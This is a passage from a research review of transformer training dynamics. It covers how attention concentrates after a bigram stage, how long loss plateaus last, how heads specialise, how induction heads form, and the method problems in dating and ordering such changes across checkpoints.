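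Suppose the target letter is S. The ideal model puts all its attention on S whenever S appears and gives S a large output weight. Han and Ghoshdastidar start with even attention and take one gradient step on the attention scores. They prove that for any initial output weights and any alphabet of at least nine letters, the model still makes substantial errors for some target letter, even with the best possible output weights afterwards. If they instead take the first step on the output weights, S gains a larger weight than the other letters. One attention step and further training of the output weights can then bring the error as close to zero as desired.

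The failure applies to a single attention step, so it doesn't rule out success when all the weights train together. With joint training, Han and Ghoshdastidar found that the output weights still separated S from the other letters before attention did. A model with many heads may also need less attention training. If each letter already had a head tuned to it, training the output weights alone would be enough. The three-step order usually did better than the alternatives on other artificial tasks, but Han and Ghoshdastidar didn't test it on natural text.

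### Bigrams first, then context

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated what the weights contain at the start of training on any text. Their model has several attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and its initial weights are close to zero. Let $r$ be the number of training steps times the learning rate. For many small steps, the weights are approximately

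$$W_{\text{out}}\approx r\,B,\qquad V\approx\frac{r^2}{2}\,\Phi^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T},\qquad W_{\text{QK}}\approx\frac{r^4}{8}\,Q$$

Here $B$ records how often each token directly follows another, and $\Phi$ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text. $Q$ combines these statistics to estimate how useful one token is for predicting what follows another. $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the output weights, $V$ contains the value weights, and $W_{\text{QK}}$ contains the combined query and key weights that determine attention.

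The powers of $r$ come from how gradients pass through the network. The output weights receive a gradient from the first step, so they grow in proportion to $r$. The gradient for the values passes through the output weights, so it is proportional to $r$ and adds up to $r^2/2$ over training. The gradient for attention passes through both the output weights and the values, so it is proportional to $r\times r^2/2$ and adds up to $r^4/8$. At $r=0.02$, the three coefficients are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002.

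The early output weights thus resemble a bigram table, which helps explain why language models go through a bigram stage. Next, the values pick up information about the wider context while attention is still spread almost evenly. At that point, a model can use information about which words occurred earlier but can't pick out a particular one. This fits with what Adler and colleagues found in Pythia models, where replacing the attention outputs with averages hardly changed the loss up to about step 100.

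The theorem covers only the beginning of training. In the paper's main experiment, with three layers, 200 tokens of context and a learning rate of 0.005, it applies to the first five steps. At that point, its error bound for the query and key weights is more than a thousand times the predicted coefficient, so support for the prediction about these weights has to come from experiments.

Im and colleagues trained the three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The cosine similarity between the actual and predicted weights stayed above 0.998 over 100 passes through the data. At ten times the learning rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the weights but not their size, so the result supports the predictions about which statistics the weights contain but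 does not directly test how much more slowly attention grows.

They also compared the predictions with Pythia 1.4B, using statistics from web text. The match was strong early in training, except for attention in the first layer, and weakened as training continued. Individual heads began to differ sooner in a middle layer than in an early or late one. Pythia has feed-forward layers and several heads per layer, so this comparison used correlations between tokens and is less direct than the one on TinyStories.

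### How long the plateau lasts

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) works out how long attention takes to concentrate in a very simple model. The input is $T$ random $d$-dimensional vectors, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last one. The model applies a matrix to a weighted average of the vectors and has to learn both the attention weights and the matrix.

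Two quantities describe its progress. One is $w$, which measures how far the matrix has moved towards the correct one, and the other is the score advantage $\Delta$ of the last position. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+\Delta}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt}=\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

The matrix starts to learn immediately, but attention learns only in proportion to what the matrix has already learned. Solving the equations gives $w=\sinh(t/T\sqrt d)$ and $\Delta=\cosh(t/T\sqrt d)-1$. When $w$ reaches 0.1, $\Delta$ is only about 0.005. Each then speeds up the other, and the loss falls sharply after a long plateau. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is approximately

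$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\big(\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d\big)$$

With $d=64$ and $\varepsilon=0.8$, the predicted time is about 2,600 units for 100 positions and 5,700 for 200, so doubling the context slightly more than doubles the time. Simulations closely matched the predicted scaling.

Repetition shortens the plateau, both within a context and across examples. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the context, uniform attention gives it a total weight of $B/T$, and the plateau becomes about $B$ times shorter. Across examples, suppose that with probability $p$ the relevant vector is the same special vector. The model quickly learns what to do with that vector, which gives attention an early signal that also helps with all the other vectors. The plateau then shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}$, or about 4 for $d=64$ and $p=0.5$.

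Zucchet and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a harder version of the task, in which a marker identified the relevant position, which varied. The plateau still grew with context length $T$, but only as $T^{0.8}$, so doubling the context made it about 1.7 times as long. The exponents depended on the task, the architecture and the optimiser. They used Adam, and replacing it with plain gradient descent made the plateau much longer.

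In another task, the model saw a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys and had to return its value. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long, possibly because two layers had to learn selective attention together. Attention concentrated in both layers at the same time, so the order that Bietti and colleagues found by freezing weights may be hard to see in ordinary training.

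Repeating the relevant key within the context made learning up to four times faster, and repeating keys across examples made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition encouraged shortcuts, such as returning the most frequent value, which failed on test lists without repeats. Text contains many repeated names and phrases, which might help attention concentrate sooner, but Zucchet and colleagues didn't test natural text.

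### Attention can spread out again

These theories describe attention becoming steadily sharper, but Chen and colleagues found that it can also concentrate and spread out in cycles. Their one-layer model learned from the chain described earlier, which either repeats the current token or draws a new one from a fixed distribution. Each cycle has four stages:

1. **Condensation.** The embeddings and output weights grow from very small values and line up along a single direction, which depends on the token frequencies. The query and key weights barely change because their gradient is close to zero.
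2. **Focus.** The model reaches a saddle point at which it predicts the overall token frequencies whatever the input. The query and key weights now grow exponentially. The score between two tokens is proportional to the product of their frequencies, so attention shifts to the most common token.
3. **Dilution.** The stronger attention changes the embeddings, pushing the common token's embedding and those of the rarer tokens in opposite directions. The rarer tokens' embeddings shrink, so their scores become less uneven and they attend less to the common token.
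4. **A new direction.** The embeddings still lie along a single line, which separates the common token from the rest but doesn't separate the rarer tokens from one another. Small differences in the rarer tokens' frequencies make this arrangement unstable, and the embeddings spread into a new direction. The process then repeats for the next most common token.

In a simulation with four tokens, with frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, attention to the most common token rose between steps 350 and 550. After that, the common token kept attending to itself while the others attended to it less. The early part of the cycle agrees with the other theories, because attention changes only after the embeddings and output weights have learned something. But the embeddings keep changing afterwards, which can undo the concentration they helped cause.

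The analysis assumes unlimited data, very long contexts and a single attention head. Chen and colleagues also trained the simplified model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories. In one WikiText example, attention from the token "continue" spread out, focused on a space, spread out again and settled on "continue" itself. The researchers followed only a handful of tokens in each dataset, so it is unclear how common the full cycle is.

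On TinyStories, tokens gradually came to attend mainly to themselves, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a move towards bigram prediction. So in this model, sharper attention can increase previous-token dependence. The result may not carry over to standard transformers, because this model has no residual connection around attention. Entropy measurements for Pythia 1.4B show no large cycles after the first 2 percent of training, but an average over heads and tokens could hide smaller ones.

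### How heads come to attend to different tokens

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found that the heads in a layer first learned the same pattern, rather than each learning a different one from the start. The researchers generated sequences in which the next token depended on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four. The most recent group had the greatest influence and the most distant group the least.

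A one-layer transformer with three heads began with even attention. By step 60, all three heads focused mainly on the most recent group. By step 300, one had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. Over the same stages, the model's predictions came close to those of a transformer that could see only four tokens, then eight, and finally twelve, so the effective Markov order rose in steps.

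The gradient formula gives nearly equal gradients to heads with nearly equal weights, so the heads all begin by moving towards the positions that reduce the loss most. Small initial differences then grow until one head moves away. While it is moving, it still attends partly to the old group of positions, so what it has learned for the new group also affects the prediction through the old one. The other heads learn to cancel this effect. When Yüksel and colleagues started all the heads with identical weights, the model learned only the first pattern and then stopped improving.

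The model learned the groups in order of importance rather than closeness, and reversing the order of importance produced the same kind of progression. When all the groups mattered equally, the model learned one first and then the other two at the same time. The mathematical analysis uses a simpler regression task with independent inputs and attention scores that depend only on position. All the experiments used artificial data.

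Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a similar process in a model whose training they could describe almost exactly. The model has to return the one vector in a sequence that contains a signal. In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign varies between sequences. All the heads first align with the constant part. Later, some align with the positive version of the varying part and others with the negative version.

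The model returns the vectors themselves, so their values are useful from the start. Attention therefore begins to learn the constant part almost immediately, without the long plateau of Zucchet and colleagues' model. This supports the explanation that attention usually starts slowly because the values and output weights are not yet useful.

The split between the heads takes longer because it grows from small random differences. If the vectors have $D$ dimensions, a head's initial alignment with the changing part is about $1/\sqrt D$. This alignment grows exponentially, so the time it takes to become large is proportional to $\ln\sqrt D$, which is 4.6 for 10,000 dimensions and 6.9 for a million. The exact time also varies between runs because the starting weights are random.

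The theory assumes a very large number of dimensions and a single layer that averages the heads' outputs. Sagitova and colleagues also experimented with images of handwritten digits, but not with text.

### Training time or amount of data?

Each training step in Sagitova and colleagues' model uses new examples, so the amount of training and the amount of data increase together. *Attention Head Specialization* separates them by fixing the number of examples, $N$, and finding the weights that fit those examples best, with a penalty on large weights. In this model, the heads specialise only when $N/D$ is above a threshold. Below that threshold, even the best-fitting weights don't pick up the changing part of the signal, so training for longer on the same examples wouldn't help.

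When the signal has several parts of different strengths, each part has its own threshold, and the weaker parts need more data. With a weak penalty, heads can also become different from one another just below the threshold by fitting random features of the examples instead of learning different parts of the signal. Different attention maps are therefore not enough to show that heads have specialised.

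The data threshold and the training time are nevertheless related. Let $\tau$ be the time at which the heads specialise when every example is new, $\epsilon$ the size of the initial weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. For very small initial weights and a strong penalty,

$$\frac{\tau}{\ln(\sqrt D/\epsilon)}=\frac{(N/D)_{\text{threshold}}}{\lambda}=\frac1C$$

where $C$ measures how steeply the loss curves downward from the starting point in the direction of the strongest part of the signal. A part that lowers the loss more steeply therefore needs both less training and less data. A sudden change during training could reflect the amount of data the model has seen, the time that small differences take to grow, or both.

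The paper also includes a test on real text, using BERT-Small models trained on different numbers of passages from books and Wikipedia. The test measured how often the best head attended from a word to its grammatical parent, such as from a noun to the verb it depends on. This score rose sharply over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes.

The test doesn't fully separate data from training time, because it used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. Models with less data usually start to overfit sooner, so their checkpoints may also have had less training. Training every model until its weights stopped changing would be a better test, and the paper suggests this as future work.

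Yüksel and colleagues found some evidence that extra training can't always make up for too little data. With small datasets, validation loss was lowest before the model had learned all three groups. In a run with 600 samples, the model concentrated on the two most influential groups and gave very little attention to the third, even as it began to overfit. The third group was also the most distant in their main setup, so with too little data the model relied on a shorter stretch of recent tokens.

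## What would show that one change leads another?

To show that one change in training leads another, researchers have to date both changes in the same run and find the same order across many runs. To show that the later change also depends on the earlier one, they have to alter one of them during training and record what happens to the other, because a consistent order alone isn't enough.

### Ways to date a change

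Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, describe three ways to date a change from the curve of a score: the step at which the score first passes a threshold, the step at which the curve is steepest, or a change point, where one straight line fitted to the curve meets the next. They used change points, fitting three lines to each model's prefix-matching score, for the flat start, the rise and the later plateau, and taking the point where the rise begins.

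These methods can disagree even on perfectly clean data. Take the S-shaped curve

$$f(t)=\frac{1}{1+(1000/t)^k}$$

where $t$ is the training step and $k$ is the steepness. On a logarithmic scale of steps this is a logistic curve, and it reaches half its final value at step 1,000 whatever the steepness. The table dates a sharp curve with $k=6$ and a gradual one with $k=2$.

| Dating method | Sharp curve | Gradual curve | Apparent leader |
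|---|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold | 693 | 333 | gradual |
| Change point, log scale | 717 | 368 | gradual |
| Steepest rise, linear scale | 945 | 577 | gradual |
| Steepest rise, log scale | 1,000 | 1,000 | neither |
| 50% threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | neither |
| 90% threshold | 1,442 | 3,000 | sharp |

The change points are approximate and assume that the middle line follows the curve's slope at its midpoint. The gradual change starts earlier and finishes later than the sharp one, so a single date can't describe its timing. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses two times instead. The first is how long a skill takes to reach a small fraction of its final strength, and the second is how much longer it takes to come within that same fraction of full strength. With a fraction of 10 percent, the two times are 693 and 749 steps for the sharp curve, and 333 and 2,667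 steps for the gradual one.

The same problem affects real models. In Pythia 1B, Xu found at least three induction heads at 6 billion tokens, by which point more than 10 percent of all heads had become attention sinks. Sinks passed 50 percent only at 300 billion tokens. Depending on the threshold, sinks formed at about the same time as the induction heads or after 50 times as many tokens.

In OLMo 1B, Xu's milestone for induction heads came at 23 billion tokens and the one for previous-token heads at 117 billion. This order could still fit the usual mechanism, in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head, because the previous-token milestone required 30 heads and an induction head may need only one.

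### Gaps between checkpoints

Checkpoints saved at each doubling of the step count can't reliably resolve a gap smaller than a factor of two. Changes at steps 520 and 1,000 both first appear at step 1,024, while changes at steps 1,020 and 1,030 first appear at different checkpoints, 1,024 and 2,048. When two changes first appear at neighbouring checkpoints, their order is certain, but the gap between them could be anything from almost nothing to nearly a factor of four.

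The public Pythia checkpoints come at step numbers that double up to 512, then at every multiple of 1,000. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* dates a change to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it, so it dates any change between steps 512 and 1,000 to step 756.

Interpolation gives a more precise number, but only by assuming a shape for the missing part of the curve. Xu's checkpoints for Pythia 1B jump from step 512 to step 3,000. If a score goes from 0 to 1 in between, linear interpolation puts the halfway point at step 1,756 and logarithmic interpolation puts it at 1,239. Xu therefore treats the joint appearance of induction heads and sinks in this model as a limit of the checkpoint spacing, not as evidence of a single transition.

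In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tested how much the choice of threshold and interpolation affects predictions of when circuits form in Pythia and OLMo models. Across three thresholds and two kinds of interpolation, the median error ranged from 4.4 to 13.0 percent.

### Measuring the lag within each run

Averaging runs before dating the changes can hide their order. Suppose changes A and B are both sudden and A always comes 100 steps before B, but the date of A varies between steps 1,000 and 5,000 from run to run. The two averaged curves rise slowly over about 4,000 steps and nearly coincide. If A led in half the runs and B in the other half, the averages could coincide exactly, even though the changes never happened at the same time.

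An average can also make sudden changes look gradual. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained on addition with different random seeds tended either to succeed or to fail. Their average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size, while the most common result jumped.

To test whether one change leads another, we can calculate the lag between them in each run and look at how the lags are distributed. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. A previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before the model began to copy repeated sequences, with lags between 825 and 1,125 steps. The start of copying varied more, from step 5,650 to step 7,400. The previous-token head in the slowest run therefore formed after the fastest run had started copying, so comparing dates from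 different runs could have reversed the order.

In some runs the change never happens, and leaving them out makes the typical date too early. Dong counts them as later than all the others when calculating a median. When Dong doubled the length of training for three groups of runs, these medians proved correct, while medians that left out the runs without the change had been 15 to 19 percent too low.

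### Curves that share a trend

Almost everything that improves during training does so as the loss falls, so two unrelated measures can look closely linked. The sharp and gradual curves in the example have a correlation of 0.98 across seven checkpoints, doubling from step 125 to step 8,000, although their only connection is a common midpoint.

*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) calculates correlations within each run, removes the trend over time, separately correlates the changes from one checkpoint to a later one, and doesn't count checkpoints from the same run as independent observations. These safeguards help, but they can't separate two measures that change fastest at the same time. In the example, the changes between neighbouring checkpoints still have a correlation of 0.94.

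Differences between runs are more informative. If change A helps bring about change B, runs with an early A should also have an early B. In Howe's 30 runs, the rank correlation between when the previous-token head appeared and when copying appeared was 0.977. But the time when the training loss passed a well-chosen threshold gave the same correlation, with a median lead of only 50 steps. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether the head determined when copying appeared or some runs were faster at everything.

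Even if one change regularly comes before another, it may not be sufficient to produce it. Howe also trained models on data in which attending to the preceding token was useful in itself. The previous-token head formed in all ten runs designed so that copying could not develop.

### Steps, tokens or loss

Within a single run with a fixed batch size and context length, steps and tokens seen give the same order. They can give opposite answers when runs differ. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, with $B$ sequences per training step and $C$ tokens per sequence. Induction heads began to form after $U$ steps or $N$ tokens, where

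$$U=\frac{T}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}},\qquad N=UBC=T\,B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$$

and $T$ is a constant. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23 percent but increases the number of tokens by 55 percent. So a larger batch makes induction heads form earlier by one count and later by the other.

Lags in steps also depend on the speed of training. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the previous-token head and copying became 2.27 times as long. The ratio of the two times was steadier. Across 80 runs with different settings, the warning sign typically came at about 84 percent of the time to copying. If checkpoints were saved only when the step count doubled, two changes this close would fall between the same pair of checkpoints about three times in four.

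Timing changes by the loss the model has reached corrects for some differences in training speed, but it compresses plateaus. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Between steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the correct positions grew noticeably while the loss barely moved. This slow growth would look almost instantaneous if plotted against loss. Loss also can't be used to time whether a change comes before a loss drop, and it isn't comparable between datasets that differ in how predictable they are.

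### Changing attention during training

An intervention can test whether a change in attention matters, but the result depends on when the researcher intervenes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* starts with the last checkpoint at which a Pythia model fails a task, and replaces the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovers most of the improvement in the probability of the correct answer between the two checkpoints. The rest of the earlier model could therefore already use the new patterns, but the test doesn't show what would have happened if attention had changed much sooner.

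Gopalani and Hu intervened during training instead. Multiplying the attention weights on the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 made it much longer. They also trained models with some parts fixed in their final state. Fixing the attention pattern almost eliminated the plateau, but fixing the feed-forward layer or the embeddings did not. The comparisons with the feed-forward layer and embeddings matter because fixing any part in its final state might have made the task easier.

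But more training doesn't always make attention more useful. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer model on invented biographies, then restarted training with attention patterns taken from saved checkpoints of a reference model. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the restarted training had no plateau. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because early attention favoured words that indicate the type of fact over the person's name.

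### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used clamping to find which parts of an induction circuit delay the others. From the first training step, they replaced some of the network's internal values with ideal ones and let the rest of the network learn normally.

Each input consisted of two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a character from one of the same two classes. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the answer in the context. A two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers first plateaued at 50 percent accuracy, choosing between the two labels at random. Its loss then dropped sharply as induction heads formed.

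For the clamping experiments, they concentrated on a circuit with one induction head in the second layer.

| What the researchers clamped | What the model still had to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Everything else | Almost the same |
| Full output of the previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
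| Copying the label to the output | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| Attention of the induction head | Copying | Smooth fall |

They conclude that three subcircuits have to develop together. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, another matches the current character to its earlier occurrence, and a third copies the label to the output. The model learns matching or copying fairly smoothly when the rest of the circuit already works, so the long plateau comes mainly from the parts depending on one another. Perfect attention in a previous-token head did not remove the plateau on its own.

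The data determine which part causes the longest delay. Adding character classes made matching slower to learn but did not slow copying. Copying became much slower to learn when there were more labels, while matching was unaffected.

Singh and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, inserting ideal parts into checkpoints from ordinary training. Copying then seemed to appear suddenly, because in those runs it had developed alongside the unfinished parts. Clamping throughout training showed that copying could develop smoothly.

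Clamping can have side effects. The clamp on the previous-token step made the task easier by separating information that the network normally has to disentangle. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. The experiments also didn't measure previous-token dependence. During the plateau, the model was already using the context to narrow five possible labels down to two.

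### A test for shared structure

A similar experiment could test whether shared structure requires selective attention, either for computation common to many inputs within one model or for computation common to separately trained models. The design would be:

1. Before training, choose thresholds for attention selectivity, previous-token dependence and shared structure. Measure previous-token dependence from output probabilities, since the measures can disagree, and don't measure shared structure from attention maps, which would build the link into the result.
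2. Train several models normally, with frequent checkpoints around the expected changes.
3. Repeat each run with the same initial weights and data order, but keep attention even in every head until well after it would normally have become selective. Then let it learn.
4. Repeat each run again, this time supplying attention patterns from a trained model from the start.
5. As a control, leave attention alone and delay another component, such as the feed-forward layers, so that the loss falls about as slowly as in the delayed-attention runs.

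If shared structure requires selective attention, it should be absent while attention is held even, appear once attention is allowed to become selective, and form early when the model is given trained attention patterns. If it forms on schedule while attention is even, it doesn't require selectivity. If the control delays it as much as holding attention even does, it may depend on general training progress.

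Small models can vary a lot between seeds, so comparing each altered run with the normal run from the same seed is important. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that, in networks with about 12,000 parameters, apparent effects on how often models grokked disappeared after runs were paired by seed.

The delay has to cover every head, because unblocked heads could take over the work of blocked ones. In Singh and colleagues' model, each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task without the other seven. Heads that attend evenly still pass on an average of the earlier tokens, so previous-token dependence could fall before the heads are released. Measuring this dependence in every run would show whether shared structure follows its fall or the later change in selectivity.

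A test for structure common to separately trained models would need to give each model attention patterns from a different reference model. Otherwise, the models might agree only because they received the same patterns.

A model may also find another solution while its attention is restricted. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) added a term to the training loss to manipulate how strongly BERT's heads attended to grammatically related words. The model needed this attention to handle complex language, but the attention also competed with an alternative strategy that caused a separate break in the loss curve. A delayed model might therefore develop a different kind of shared structure, which a test designed for the normal model could miss.

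## Does the shift coincide with loss drops and induction heads?

The shift only partly coincides with loss drops and induction heads. In the models where researchers have tracked both, predictions start to move away from the bigram table well before induction heads form. Induction heads then bring a further, faster change, which can coincide with a visible bump in the loss.

### The bump in the loss

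Olsson and colleagues introduced the idea that induction heads form in one short window of training, with a matching bump in the loss. They studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, and six ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were variants of the small models with different training data or a modified form of attention.

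Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens (1 to 3 billion in the small models), the difference between the loss at the 50th token of the context and the lower loss at the 500th rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. The loss curve had a small bump there, the only place in training where its fall did not steadily slow down. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

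The changes in individual predictions fit the induction mechanism, because they depended more on what came earlier in the text. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

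But the same data suggest that the models had already moved beyond bigrams. Before the window, loss fell with token position until about the 50th token of a text, then levelled off. A bigram model's loss would be about the same at every position, unless the first tokens of a text were harder to predict for some other reason. Up to the bump, the small models' loss also matched that of a one-layer model, which can learn skip-trigrams. During the window, context from much further back seems to have become useful.

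The timing is known much more precisely for the small models, because Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. For the larger models, they saved one each time the step count doubled, which for most of them meant 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one checkpoint fell inside the window. All models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, which may have made their timing more alike, but small models trained only on books went through the same change.

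### Which evidence was causal

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key just before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the blend weight between 0 and 1. The new key contains the information that a previous-token head normally supplies, so a single layer can perform induction. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models gained it earlier. The timing of in-context learning therefore depends on how easily a model can build induction heads. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, clamping only the attention of a previous-token head barely changed the timing. The blended keys may help more because they provide the information in a form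 that the head can use directly.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 tests on the small models. In the models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. The method removed a head's contribution to later outputs but kept its effect on where later heads attend. Previous-token heads contribute mainly through that effect, so these tests provide little evidence about their importance.

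They rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

They did not remove heads from the large models, where other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might form in the same window. Even in small models, an induction head can do more than follow the textbook rule. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports that making a previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss difference from removing the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered only about 65 percent, and another 10 percent if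 it also matched pairs of tokens.

### Five stages in a small model

Hoogland and colleagues give the clearest order of events, because they measured bigram prediction and induction heads in the same run. They trained their two-layer model for 50,000 steps of about 100,000 tokens each, saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, and mostly analysed every tenth checkpoint.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens at the end | Main changes |
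|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Predictions approach the bigram table |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | The model learns common runs of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Previous-token heads form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.74 billion | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change found |

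The model was closest to the bigram table around step 900, but its induction heads didn't start to form until around step 8,500.

Another of their tests suggests that the model began to use earlier tokens at that point, just as its predictions moved away from the bigram table. In this model, position information enters only the queries and keys, so it can affect predictions only by changing where heads attend. Up to step 900, removing it barely changed the loss at any position tested. After that, removing it increased the loss.

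A one-layer model trained in the same way also reached this point at the same checkpoint, step 900, when it was closest to the bigram table and began to benefit from position information and improve on common n-grams. A single layer can't form the usual induction circuit, so a model doesn't need induction heads to begin moving beyond bigrams.

Hoogland and colleagues note that the order of the stages resembles the progression from bigrams to skip-trigrams to induction heads in fully trained models with zero, one and two attention layers. But their n-gram test used only runs of neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't show when the two-layer model learned skip-trigrams.

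### The local learning coefficient

The boundaries between these stages are hard to see in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues located them using the local learning coefficient, a measure of how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. A lower coefficient means the weights can change more freely, and in that sense the model is simpler.

Take all the weights near the current ones whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor,

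$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A single weight $w$ shows what this means:

- If the loss rises as $w^2$, the weight can move by up to $\sqrt\epsilon$ in either direction, which contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$.
- If it rises as $w^4$, the weight can move by up to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, which contributes 1/4.
- If the weight has no effect on the loss, it contributes nothing.

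If the permitted rise in loss becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range of the first weight shrinks by a factor of 100 and that of the second by a factor of 10, while the third can still move freely. When weights act independently, their contributions add up, so $\lambda$ is roughly half the number of parameters that the model really uses. It doesn't measure how steep the loss is, because $w^2$ and $5w^2$ both contribute 1/2.

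A network has too many weights to calculate the volume directly. Hoogland and colleagues instead took random steps around each checkpoint, with a pull towards lower loss and another towards the starting weights $w^*$. They then estimated

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big[\,\text{average loss along the way}-\text{loss at }w^*\,\big]$$

where $n\beta$ sets how strongly the steps favour low loss. If there are many ways to change the weights harmlessly, the average loss stays low and so does the estimate.

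A stage boundary is a point where the coefficient briefly stops changing. Its exact position depends on the checkpoint spacing, how much the researchers smooth the curve, and how flat the curve must be to count as a boundary. The theory also defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, which a model partway through training has usually not reached. The estimates were nevertheless stable, and the first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different seeds.

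The coefficient fell during stage 3, so the model became simpler by this measure while its previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues cannot fully explain this. A noticeable bump in the loss followed. In the one-layer model, the coefficient fell between steps 400 and 900, and a bump followed there too, so a bump alone does not show that induction heads are forming. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had no bump, so the bump may depend on the training setup. One possible reason is the small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, which makes each common pair more frequent and may make the end of the bigram stage more prominent.

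Hoogland and colleagues used the same method on a transformer that had to infer a linear rule from pairs of numbers in its context. For the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict without using the context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the earlier pairs. Several heads developed sharply concentrated attention only near the end of that period, after much of the gain in in-context learning.

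### Looking at one head at a time

A coefficient for the whole model can't show which part has changed, so researchers also measure how much freedom each head has by varying its weights and keeping the others fixed. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) extended this in *Embryology of a Language Model*, using the same two-layer model. They estimated how each head's coefficient would respond if a particular next token became slightly more likely in a particular context. This response, which they call a susceptibility, indicates whether the head tends to promote or suppress that token.

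For pairs of tokens that repeat within a text, the average susceptibilities stayed small until about step 2,000, then changed slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when they began to change rapidly. The induction head's keys also drew more strongly on the previous-token head's output, gradually from about step 2,000 and faster from about step 8,500. Most of the rise in prefix-matching scores came after that. The induction circuit therefore began to form during the n-gram stage, thousands of steps before the usual test could detect it.

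Wang and colleagues also found a structure unrelated to induction. The heads' susceptibilities for spaces and line breaks began to change around step 1,000, soon after the model stopped predicting like a bigram table. By step 9,000, spaces that followed other spaces had formed a separate group, and by the end of training the model distinguished them by how many spaces came before. A bigram table can't do this because it treats every space the same way. How the model counts spaces is unknown, and the structure may be prominent only because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces.

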